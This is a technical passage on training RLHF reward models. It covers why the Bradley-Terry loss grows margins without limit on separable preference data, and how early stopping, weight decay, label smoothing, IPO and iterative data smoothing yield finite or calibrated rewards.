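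Disagreement among people makes the training data non-separable only if the same pair receives conflicting labels. For a pair on which people split 70 to 30, two independent labels conflict with probability 0.42, and ten include at least one disagreement with probability 0.97. With one label per pair, disagreement makes some labels hard to predict, but a large network can fit them individually.

Any fixed network eventually runs out of capacity as labels accumulate, and a finite optimum then returns. Reward modelling is far from that limit, since developers start with billions of parameters and collect at most a few million labels. The argument for unlimited growth is weaker on training time, because a network that could fit every label won't necessarily do so in one or two epochs. In the ten-comparison example, nothing dramatic happens before t = 1,000.

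### Homogeneous networks

For networks in which every layer learns, the clearest results are about homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c^L. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that an ordinary layered network with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is homogeneous if it has no connections that skip layers and no constant terms beyond the first layer. Its order is then the number of layers. A margin is the difference between two outputs of the same network, so it scales the same way, and theorems about two-class problems carry over to reward models.

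Lyu and Li assume a loss with an exponential tail, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, and a network that at some point in training gets every label right with a little to spare. The average loss must fall below ln 2 / n, in the version that *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) gives. A pair with a margin of zero contributes exactly ln 2 / n on its own, so below that threshold every margin must be positive. Under gradient flow, three things then follow:

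- The training loss tends to zero.
- The length of the parameter vector θ grows like (ln t)^(1/L).
- The direction of θ tends towards directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.

The margins scale with the L-th power of the length, so they grow like ln t however many layers the network has. The growth itself follows from one equation. By a theorem of Euler's, moving θ outwards along its own direction raises a margin m at a rate proportional to L·m, which gives

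d/dt (½‖θ‖²) = (L/n) Σ (1 − σ(mᵢ)) · mᵢ

Once every margin is positive, so is the right-hand side, and θ can only get longer.

The result about the direction is weaker than its counterpart for linear models because, as Vardi points out, the first-order conditions do not guarantee even a local maximum of the margin. Vardi also warns against relying on the infinite limit, since in some simple networks a run stopped at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ can end at a solution that still depends on the scale of the initial weights.

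The threshold is also very low, about 0.0000035 for InstructGPT's 198,000 pairs, so the theorem does not apply while even one pair is undecided. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and margins can grow well before the loss falls that far, as they do in the ten-comparison example. Even so, a single epoch is unlikely to reach the stage of training that the theorem describes.

Logarithmic growth also depends on the step size. Lyu and Li trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, raising the step size as the loss fell. After 9,000 epochs the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which requires every margin to exceed 1,800. Reaching that loss with a constant step size would take e^1800 units of time.

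*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks that are only approximately homogeneous when their parameters are large. These include networks with skip connections and with activations common in language models, such as GELU and SwiGLU. The parameters again grow like a power of ln t and converge in direction. The starting condition is stricter, since the loss must be small relative to the network's departure from exact homogeneity. The proofs use the exponential loss.

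### Adam can raise margins much faster

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. A tiny gradient can therefore produce as large a step as a big one, which removes the main reason rewards grow slowly under plain gradient descent.

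An idealised version of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so every parameter moves by exactly the step size each time. On the single pair, 100,000 steps of size 0.0001 take the margin to 10. Gradient descent with the same step size and number of steps reaches a margin of 2.2 at t = 10.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove a result of this kind for linear models. They assume that each step uses the whole dataset and that the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. The training loss is then at most a constant times e^(−γt/4), where t is the sum of the step sizes and γ is the largest value the smallest margin can take when every weight is between −1 and 1. The smallest margin must therefore grow at least in proportion to t, not ln t. The weights also converge to a different direction under Adam, which maximises the smallest margin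 relative to the largest absolute weight, while gradient descent maximises it relative to the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

In the example with ten comparisons, sign-only updates make a private weight grow as fast as any other, even though its feature is weak. The model fits all ten labels by about t = 6.5 instead of t = 1,530, and by t = 100 all the margins are close to 10. The shared weight rises to about 0.8 and then falls back towards 0.42. It no longer has to grow, because the private weights supply nearly all of the margin. So unlimited growth on the training pairs produces extreme rewards for new responses only if the growing weights belong to features that those responses share.

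These figures assume that every step uses all ten pairs. In ordinary training a step uses a small batch, and a private feature gets a gradient only when its own pair is in the batch. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) analyses the extreme case of one example per step and constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the same separator as gradient descent. The direction Adam converges to therefore depends on the batches and the data, and the full-batch results do not reliably predict it.

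Growth under Adam on separable data is fast at first but eventually slows. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant ε to the denominator, by default 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch. When the gradients become much smaller than ε, the steps shrink with them, and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, work out when this happens for linear models trained on full batches. The size of the weights at that point is on the order of ln(1/ε), which is about 18.4 for the default ε.

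On the single pair, this is a margin of about 18, at which the model gives the rejected response a chance of one in 100 million. Growth therefore stays fast up to any margin likely to matter in practice. If the step size at step t falls as t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, the changeover comes after a number of steps that is a power of ln(1/ε). Getting close to gradient descent's separator takes far more steps, a power of 1/ε, and a reward model's training would end well before then.

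For networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends margin results to Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. In all of its theorems, the parameters grow without limit. The theorems again require homogeneity, which transformers lack.

### Transformers and the final normalisation layer

Reward models are transformers, and a transformer usually has a normalisation layer just before the reward is computed. This layer rescales the internal vector of d entries to a length of about √d and multiplies each entry by a trained number, its gain. The linear head η then turns the result into a reward. Writing g for the gains and g∘η for the entry-by-entry product of gains and head weights, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

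|r| ≤ √d · ‖g∘η‖

Some normalisation layers also add a trained constant to each entry. It shifts both responses' rewards equally, so it cancels in the margin.

With fixed gains and head weights, the margins therefore have a ceiling of 2√d·‖g∘η‖, and they can grow without limit only if those weights grow. If d is 4,096, as in LLaMA 7B, and g∘η has length 1, the ceiling is 128, and a margin of 10 is less than 8% of that. The layers below the head can raise the margins a long way just by moving the internal vectors of preferred and rejected responses apart, so a head of constant length doesn't show that the reward scale has stopped growing.

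Nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss holds the head back. The reward is linear in η whatever the layers below compute, so Euler's argument applies to the head alone. Under gradient flow,

d/dt (½‖η‖²) = (1/n) Σ (1 − σ(mᵢ)) · mᵢ

If the average training loss ever falls below ln 2 / n, all the margins stay positive from then on and the head keeps growing, because gradient flow never raises the loss.

The loss also tends to zero. If it stayed above some positive level, at least one pair would keep a moderate margin, and the right-hand side would stay above some constant s > 0. No term on that side can exceed 0.28, so ‖η‖² grows at most in proportion to t. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again, the loss would fall at a rate of at least s²/‖η‖², and therefore at least as fast as some positive constant divided by t. Over unlimited time the total fall would be infinite, which is impossible because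 the loss cannot go below zero. Since the loss tends to zero, every margin tends to infinity, and g∘η must grow without limit too.

Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) prove a related inequality for the exponential loss in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Their theory lets different parameters scale at different rates. In a network with normalisation layers, the scale of the output can come entirely from the last layer, while the rates for the earlier layers are zero.

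The more detailed theorems do not apply to transformers. Lyu and Li's results require that multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the network's output by a fixed power of c, and transformers do not have this property. Cai and colleagues say that normalisation layers and softmax attention, the standard mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, violate their conditions because the outputs of these components stay bounded however large the parameters become.

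A transformer with a linear head satisfies Kunin and colleagues' scaling condition, but their theorem about the limiting direction also assumes that the suitably rescaled parameters converge. If only the head has a non-zero scaling rate, all the parameters below it must settle at finite values, which they may not do. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves, under technical assumptions, that in a minimal attention model the weights that determine which tokens receive attention grow like the logarithm of training time. This happens even with the squared loss, and even where finite weights might have been enough. Such growth sharpens attention but does not in itself make the rewards larger, so growing weights inside a transformer are not evidence of growing rewards.

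Transformers therefore have no finite optimum on separable data, and under gradient flow their rewards grow without limit once the loss is low enough. The logarithmic rate and the maximum-margin direction are less certain, because they are extrapolated from simpler models. No theorem here predicts how large the margins will be at the end of an epoch with Adam and small batches, so they have to be measured.

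## The early-stopping view: the time of stopping decides what is learned

Reward models are trained for a finite time. On the early-stopping view, what a model learns therefore depends on how far training has gone when it stops, and where the rewards would go in the limit matters little. Stopping acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and it can do so even if the loss has no finite optimum.

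The example with ten comparisons suggests how wide the range of good stopping times can be. Responses that cite a source win seven of the ten, and weak private features let the model memorise the other three labels. Under gradient flow the shared weight is 0.84 at t = 20 and 0.88 at t = 1,000. A model stopped anywhere between those times predicts that a new response with a source will win 70 or 71% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, its population loss is within 0.001 of the minimum, 0.611. By t = 100,000 the population loss has risen to 0.784, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same reward.

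### Early stopping in logistic regression

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that something similar happens in a class of linear models. These models correspond to training only the final layer of a reward model, so a pair with feature difference x has margin w·x. The vector x follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The labels follow the logistic model with true weights w*, so the setting is well specified, meaning that w* gives exactly the right probabilities. The true margins are moderate, so the labels are noisy and people's preferences are not separable. But the model is overparameterised, because the features vary in at least as many independent directions as there are training pairs, n, and the training data are therefore almost surely separable.

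Gradient descent starts from zero weights, and with small enough steps the training loss falls steadily. Wu and colleagues stop it as soon as the training loss is as low as that of the true weights, or of a shortened version w*ₖ that keeps only the k components that contribute most to the margins. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess of the population loss over its minimum is then at most a constant times

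√( tr(Σ) · ‖w*ₖ‖² · ln²(n/δ) / n ) + vₖ

provided that tr(Σ) · ‖w*ₖ‖² is at least 1. Here tr(Σ) is the total variance of the features, and vₖ is the variance that the omitted components contribute to the true margins. If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms tend to zero. With a well-chosen stopping time, the population loss therefore approaches its minimum in every problem of this kind.

The predicted probabilities are therefore well calibrated, because their mean squared error is at most half the excess population loss. If the excess is 0.02, for example, the root-mean-square error is at most 10 percentage points.

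The proof rests on an inequality that holds at every step t, for step size η and any fixed weights u:

‖wₜ − u‖² / (2ηt) + L(wₜ) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖² / (2ηt)

As long as the training loss L(wₜ) is above L(u), the distance from wₜ to u can't exceed the length of u, so wₜ is at most twice as long as u. If u is the true weight vector, the learned weights stay at most twice its length up to the last step before stopping. Most proofs behind the statistical view have to assume a bound on the rewards, but here the stopping time provides one.

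If training never stops, the weights grow without limit on separable data while their direction converges. The predicted probability for almost every new pair then tends to 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the population loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. On a pair where 70% of people prefer one response, a prediction of 100% is off by 30 percentage points, and a prediction of 0% is off by 70. More labels don't help as long as the model has enough features to separate them.

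Shrinking all the rewards after training would reduce the overconfidence, but it can't fix a bad ranking. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues show that any linear model that gets all n training labels right has an error rate above the best possible one by at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving this gap requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand labels to a trillion, so the number of labels needed grows exponentially as the target excess error shrinks. With early stopping, it grows only polynomially. If the true weights have a fixed finite length, the upper bound on the excess error falls roughly as n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels.

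The exponential result requires that only a few components matter and that the number of feature directions exceeds n by a factor of about ln n. In some other high-dimensional settings, the maximum-margin solution ranks new examples well despite noisy labels, which statisticians call benign overfitting. The damage to calibration therefore occurs in more settings than the damage to ranking.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation of 1,000 labelled examples in 2,000 dimensions. The i-th feature has variance 1/i², the first 100 true weights are 1, and the rest are 0. The true margins have a standard deviation of about 1.3, and a margin of that size corresponds to a 78% majority. Partway through training, the population loss and the error rate both came close to their lowest possible values, then rose again as the model began to fit all the labels.

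### Stopping and ridge penalties

A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. Because the penalty grows with the weights, the sum always has a finite optimum, even on separable data. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after t steps of size η with the ridge solution for λ = 1/(ηt), so doubling the length of a run corresponds to halving the penalty. They prove that, for any smooth convex loss and small enough η, the distance between the two is at most ‖wₜ‖/√2 at every step. The stopped weights are therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge solution, and the angle between them is at most 45°.

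For the single pair with one label, gradient flow reaches a margin of about 4.6 at t = 100, and a ridge penalty with λ = 0.01 gives 3.4. Both margins depend on the developer's choice of t or λ, and neither measures how many people would agree with the label.

The guarantee is loose, since two linear reward models whose weights are 45° apart disagree on a quarter of new pairs if features vary equally in all directions. On separable data, the two solutions usually get closer as training continues. Under a common condition on the pairs with the smallest margins, the distance between the solutions tends to zero if λ is chosen suitably at each step, even though both solutions grow without limit. But Wu and colleagues also construct a dataset of two examples on which the distance goes to infinity, extremely slowly, for any choice of λ.

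With squared loss, stopping gradient flow at time t has a similar effect to ridge regression with λ = 1/t. In a direction where the features have variance s, gradient flow covers a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the way to the final weight by time t, and ridge covers st/(1 + st). These fractions are nearly 1.00 and 0.91 at st = 10, and 0.095 and 0.091 at st = 0.1, so both methods fit mainly the directions of large variance. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) treats early stopping in least squares as a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and decays during training. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general way to relate runs of finite length to explicit penalties, which also covers mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent.

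### Why developers train for about one epoch

The first epoch is likely to differ from later ones. If the labelled pairs are independent, each batch in the first epoch contains labels the model has never used, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss, which normally has a finite optimum. From the second epoch on, the estimate is biased because the model has already adjusted to the labels in the batch. The argument for unlimited growth depends on returning to the same labels many times.

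When a contractor ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass over the comparisons can train the model on the same response eight times. Lambert writes that scattering these comparisons across the dataset makes the reward model overfit, and that developers typically put all the comparisons for a prompt in the same batch.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch because more epochs quickly led to overfitting and clearly raised the validation loss, the loss on labelled pairs kept out of training. The number of epochs mattered much more than the learning rate, which the researchers could change by up to 50% with similar results. Zhu and colleagues took this overfitting as a reason to change the training method.

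Most reward models are still trained for a single epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* trains on 82,000 pairs in batches of 256, which takes about 320 steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses one epoch for reward models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also use one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Lambert, in the November 2026 version of his book, gives the same reason as OpenAI for training for one epoch, which is to avoid overfitting.

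Some of the exceptions train only a small part of the network. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes two epochs of training with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights. The validation loss levelled off during the second epoch. When the researchers trained every parameter, they stopped after one epoch because models trained this way overfit more easily. *OR Else* (2026) describes three epochs on 8,000 pairs, but only for a head of about a million parameters on top of a frozen language model.

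Epochs are only a rough measure of training time. Under gradient flow, time is the sum of the step sizes, so tripling the learning rate should have about the same effect as tripling the number of epochs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) allows a check of this, because it trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, on the same 270,000 preference pairs, with three learning rates and one to three epochs. The table orders the runs by the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs.

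| Learning rate (millionths) | Epochs | Learning rate × epochs | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 57.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 55.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 52.9 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 49.8 |

The two runs with a product of 3 scored the same, and scores rise to a peak at 6 and then fall. The early-stopping view predicts this pattern, which suggests that one epoch has no special status. At the highest learning rate, even one epoch was probably too long. Some of the differences are noise, since two runs with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. Large steps can also damage what the language model learned before, which would lower the scores for a different reason.

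### How to choose the stopping time

Wu and colleagues' stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, and they present their theorem as a guarantee for a well-tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. In practice, the stopping time can be chosen using the average loss on held-out comparisons, which estimates the population loss. Aouad and colleagues used the loss on 512 such comparisons to choose their learning rate. Because they had fixed the number of epochs at one, choosing the learning rate in effect set the stopping time.

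A sample of that size can detect large errors but not small ones. In the example about citing sources, if the shared weight drifts from 0.85 to 1.36, the predicted chance of winning rises from 70% to 80% and the population loss rises by 0.026. On 512 new pairs, the increase in loss would be about 2.5 times its standard error.

Many developers look at accuracy instead of validation loss. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained reward models until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. In a separate analysis with five epochs of training, accuracy hardly fell. Validation loss can reveal both that training has distorted the ranking and that the rewards have become too large. Accuracy can reveal only the first, because it doesn't depend on the size of the margins. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports choosing a reward model mainly by its accuracy on RewardBench.

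Validation loss has weaknesses too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several small reward models for five epochs and then optimised policies against them. Small differences in validation loss did not predict which reward models the policies would exploit, and the one with the highest loss was not exploited. This is probably because optimisation finds responses that are rare among the held-out pairs.

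Further evidence comes from language models trained to imitate example answers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), validation loss was lowest by about two epochs and had risen by 40–120% after eight on the harder tasks, yet the judged quality of the answers held steady or improved. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar split between validation loss and accuracy on reasoning problems. Both papers warn against relying on validation loss alone. The warning applies less to reward models, because RLHF uses the numerical rewards, whose size affects the balance with the KL penalty.

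A poorer ranking doesn't always produce a poorer policy. At the highest learning rate in *RewardBench 2*, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the benchmark score from 55.6 to 49.8. When the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers, average performance on other tasks fell from 51.5 to 48.0. The score of policies trained with reinforcement learning barely changed, from 60.7 to 60.2. It therefore makes sense to use several measures, including one that resembles the reward model's eventual use. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), on learning rewards for video games and simulated robots, tracks loss, accuracy and an alignment score, and stops training after 50 epochs without improvement.

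No single stopping time suits every feature. Suppose a feature appears in one pair in a hundred, and responses that have it win 70% of the time. Its gradient is a hundred times smaller than if it appeared in every pair, so at t = 100 its weight is only about 0.18, which predicts a 54% chance of winning. A run long enough to learn this feature may also be long enough to memorise labels elsewhere. Adam learns rare features faster but also memorises labels faster.

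### Beyond linear models

The most serious gap in the theory is that Wu and colleagues' theorems cover linear models, while reward models are networks whose features change during training. They write that even for logistic regression, the methods that work for the squared loss do not carry over, and that there is no general reason why gradient descent should pass near the population optimum as its parameters grow without bound.

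One part of the argument does extend to networks. Under gradient flow, the loss L falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, and the parameters θ move at a speed equal to that length. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ √( t · (L₀ − Lₜ) )

If all responses start with nearly equal rewards, the initial loss is about 0.69, so the parameters can move at most about 0.83·√t. A short run therefore limits how far the parameters can move, even if the loss has no finite optimum. But this bound doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

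It also doesn't hold for Adam, whose steps can stay large when the gradients are tiny. This can leave much less time between learning the shared feature and memorising the exceptions, as in the ten-comparison example. For reward models trained with Adam, the case for early stopping rests on experiments. The most direct support is that Anthropic's early helpfulness models were very well calibrated after about one epoch.

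## The redesign view: a changed loss can have a finite optimum

Some researchers prefer to change the loss instead of relying on early stopping. If the loss eventually rises as the margin grows, it can have a finite optimum even on labels that a network can fit perfectly. Several changes give the loss a minimum for a pair in which the same response always wins, where the Bradley-Terry loss has none. They differ in the margin they lead to and in how they treat pairs on which people disagree.

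### Label smoothing and margin penalties

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing rate of ε, the loss on a pair with margin m is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

This is also the population loss for a pair on which a share 1 − ε of people prefer the winner. Its minimum is at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Smoothing adds a small win for the loser to every comparison, so every arrow in Ford's condition gets a reverse arrow. The single ranking of four responses had no finite optimum without smoothing. At ε = 0.1 it has one, with rewards of about 1.94, 0.60, −0.60 and −1.94. The top and bottom responses are 3.9 apart rather than 2.2, because four rewards have to fit six pairwise labels.

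A margin penalty adds (λ/2)m² to the Bradley-Terry loss. For a pair in which the same response always wins, the optimal margin m satisfies σ(−m) = λm. At λ = 0.01, this gives a margin of 3.4, the same as the earlier ridge penalty. Making the penalty ten times weaker raises the margin only to 5.2.

The similarly named margin loss is instead meant to require larger margins for stronger preferences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses it as a baseline, alongside label smoothing. The loss replaces m in the Bradley-Terry loss with m − m₀, where m₀ is the difference between the two responses' recorded ratings. It still has no finite optimum on a pair in which the same response always wins.

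The table gives the best margin for a pair when the model can set that margin freely. The last row is the squared loss of identity preference optimisation, explained later in this section.

| Loss | Always won | Won 99% of the time | Won 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | infinite | 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| Margin penalty, λ = 0.01 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.81 |
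| Squared loss, τ = 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The finite values in the first column depend only on ε, λ or τ, which the developer chooses. The second column shows the resulting distortion. If 99% of people prefer a response, label smoothing leads the model to predict 89%, and more labels on that pair would not correct it. A developer who knows ε can undo the distortion by computing (σ(m) − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.89 back into 0.99. This correction is exact only if the model can set each margin separately. RLHF normally uses the uncorrected rewards.

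Data on how often labelers agree could make the choice of ε less arbitrary. If the same share q of people preferred the better response in every pair, two labelers would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% then gives q = 0.84, which suggests ε = 0.16 and a margin of 1.6 on a pair where one response always wins. Real pairs vary a great deal, so this ε would be too large for clear cases and too small for close ones.

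A finite optimum also doesn't stop a model from memorising labels. In the example with ten comparisons, the private features let the model give every pair the same margin c. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 therefore brings all ten margins to 2.2, including those of the three outvoted pairs. Under gradient flow from zero, the shared weight for citing a source ends at about 0.4c. With ε = 0.1 that is 0.88, which predicts that a response with a source wins 71% of the time. This is close to the true 70% only by coincidence, since ε = 0.01 gives a weight of 1.84, which predicts 86%.

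### Weight decay and bounded output heads

Weight decay penalises the parameters instead of the margins. It applies the ridge penalty described earlier, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to all of a network's parameters and guarantees a finite optimum for the network too. For a linear model, the penalty at the optimum can't exceed ln 2, the loss with all weights at zero, so the weight vector's length is at most √(2 ln 2/λ), or 11.8 at λ = 0.01. The bound on the margins also depends on the size of the features.

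This difference matters in the ten-comparison example, where a private feature of size 0.1 needs a weight of 10 to add 1 to a margin. Weight decay penalises such large weights heavily, which discourages memorising. At λ = 0.01 the shared weight settles at 0.81, and the three outvoted pairs keep margins of about −0.74. The model learns the shared feature without memorising the exceptions, which none of the losses in the table achieves.

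In a transformer, the protection depends on which parameters the penalty covers. Training code often exempts the gains of normalisation layers from it. Doubling the gains before the reward head and halving the head's weights then leaves every reward unchanged but lowers the penalty, so the penalty no longer limits the rewards. Weight decay may also be too slow to matter. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink them by only 0.03%.

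Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, nevertheless think regularising the reward model is an important reason standard RLHF works. In their view, it helps that trained reward models stay well short of infinite rewards, because this keeps the policy closer to its starting model.

A bounded output head limits the rewards directly. For example, the model could compute r = B · tanh(z), where z is the usual output and tanh rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either. No margin can then exceed 2B. But when one response in a pair always wins, the loss keeps falling as the margin approaches 2B, so z still grows without limit and the loss has no finite optimum in the parameters. Learning is also slow near the limits. At z = 3 the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so a response that the model wrongly scores near the maximum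 gets about a hundredth of the correction it would get at z = 0.

In what seems to be the closest published experiment, Xie and colleagues added a normalisation layer just before the reward head of a 2-billion-parameter model. Like a transformer's usual final normalisation, this layer doesn't stop the head's weights from growing. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed at 72.25%, though it rose on safety pairs and fell on reasoning pairs. This is weak evidence that normalisation has little effect on overall accuracy, and it doesn't show how a strict bound would affect it.

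### Identity preference optimisation

The best-known redesign comes from methods that train the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats the policy itself as a reward model. For a labelled pair, define

h = log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response. DPO minimises −log σ(τh), where τ is the KL coefficient. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with τh as the margin, so an always-won pair again has no finite optimum.

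Azar and colleagues' identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the dataset, minus τ times the KL divergence from π₀. A response's reward is in effect its average win rate, which can't exceed 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this bound as the reason IPO resists over-optimisation, whereas DPO's unbounded implicit reward can outweigh the KL term.

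The optimal policy is proportional to π₀ times e^(win rate/τ). Suppose there are two responses, equally common in the data, and people always prefer the first. Its average win rate is 3/4, counting a comparison with itself as a half, and the second's is 1/4. The difference of 1/2, divided by τ, gives h = 1/(2τ). For individual labels, IPO therefore minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))²

If π₀ gives both responses probability 0.5, the optimal policy gives the first a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. Under DPO, the optimal probability is 1 for every τ.

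Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. They trained simple policies for 18,000 steps with Adam. DPO always converged on the top response, while IPO stayed close to the uniform starting policy when τ was large. Solving for IPO's optimum gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and gives the top response a probability of 0.96 at τ = 0.1.

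A reward model can use the same loss with its own margin m in place of h and any positive target c. On a pair that the first response wins with probability p, the best margin is c(2p − 1). The developer can recover the preference probability as (m/c + 1)/2, but not as the sigmoid of the margin, because the best margin isn't the log-odds. In the ten-comparison example, the shared weight first settles at 0.4c, which gives a recovered probability of 70%, and stays there while the model memorises the three exceptions. Under label smoothing, the shared weight rises from 0.66 to 0.88 over the same period.

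For linear models, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives IPO's solution in closed form, as a least-squares fit multiplied by 1/(2τ). Changing τ therefore rescales all the weights and leaves the ranking unchanged. The formula requires at least as many pairs as features. With fewer pairs, many solutions fit equally well, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm.

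The fixed target can be too small to correct a policy that starts with a strong bias. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still assign a higher probability to the rejected response. If the starting model makes the rejected response 400 times as likely as the preferred one, the log of the preferred-to-rejected ratio is −6. A target of 5 raises it only to −1. A reward model whose outputs start near zero doesn't have this problem, because a margin of c always ranks the pair correctly.

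IPO's optimum also depends on which other responses are in the dataset, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit. If most of them are poor, two good responses both win nearly every comparison and get almost the same reward, even if people clearly prefer one of the two. Bradley-Terry rewards don't depend on the other responses if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) replaces the fixed dataset with pairs from the current policy. Each response is then compared with what the policy now produces, so the optimum no longer depends on an old dataset.

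Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO controls only the gap between the two log-ratios. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves h unchanged, so the policy can still move far from π₀. They argue that the optimum almost always has too few constraints to be unique. The equivalent change in a reward model is adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, which is harmless.

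### Iterative data smoothing

The changes so far treat an always-won pair with one label much like one with a hundred. Label smoothing gives both a margin of 2.2. Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to trust well-measured preferences more. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each label with a soft label y, the probability that the recorded winner is really better, which starts at 1. Every round of training then makes two updates:

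1. The model takes gradient steps on the loss, using the current soft labels.
2. Each soft label moves part of the way towards the model's own prediction: y becomes (1 − b)·y + b·σ(m).

In the neural network experiments, b was 0.7. If the model gives a recorded winner only a 30% chance of winning after the first epoch, the winner's soft label falls from 1 to 0.51. The pair then barely favours either response, so training does little to make the model memorise it.

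To explain why one epoch of ordinary training works fairly well, Zhu and colleagues analyse a single gradient step on a fixed set of responses that start with equal rewards. After the step, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A single comparison can hardly change a response's reward, so in the earlier three-response example the first response ranks highest even if the single label favours the third. But the reward depends on the number of comparisons as well as the win rate, so a response that won 60 of 100 comparisons (a net score of 20) ranks above one that won 9 of 10 (a net score of 8).

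Their analysis of longer training follows one pair. Suppose the data compare A and B k times, and A wins a share μ. With α as the model's step size, they describe the margin and the soft label by

dm/dt = αk · (μy + (1 − μ)(1 − y) − σ(m))

dy/dt = b · (σ(m) − y)

starting from m = 0 and y = 1. The margin changes at a speed proportional to αk, and the soft label at a speed proportional to b. If the pair has many comparisons, the margin reaches the log-odds of μ before the soft label has changed much. If it has few, the soft label falls to about 1/2 first, and the margin stays near zero.

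For the first case, the proof of Theorem 3.3 bounds the squared gap between σ(m) and μ at time T by the larger of 2(1 − e^(−bT)) and e^(−μ(1−μ)αkT). Both are small only if bT is small and αkT is large, so training has to stop after the margin has settled and before the soft labels have moved far. According to the theorem, the equations also have only one stationary point, at m = 0 and y = 1/2. Training too long on a contested pair would therefore erase what the model had learned, so this method too would depend on when training stops.

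The algorithm itself behaves better than these equations. They use one soft label for the whole pair and move it towards σ(m) whether A won or lost, while the algorithm gives every comparison its own soft label. For a linear model with feature differences xᵢ, zero starting weights and very small steps, the algorithm becomes

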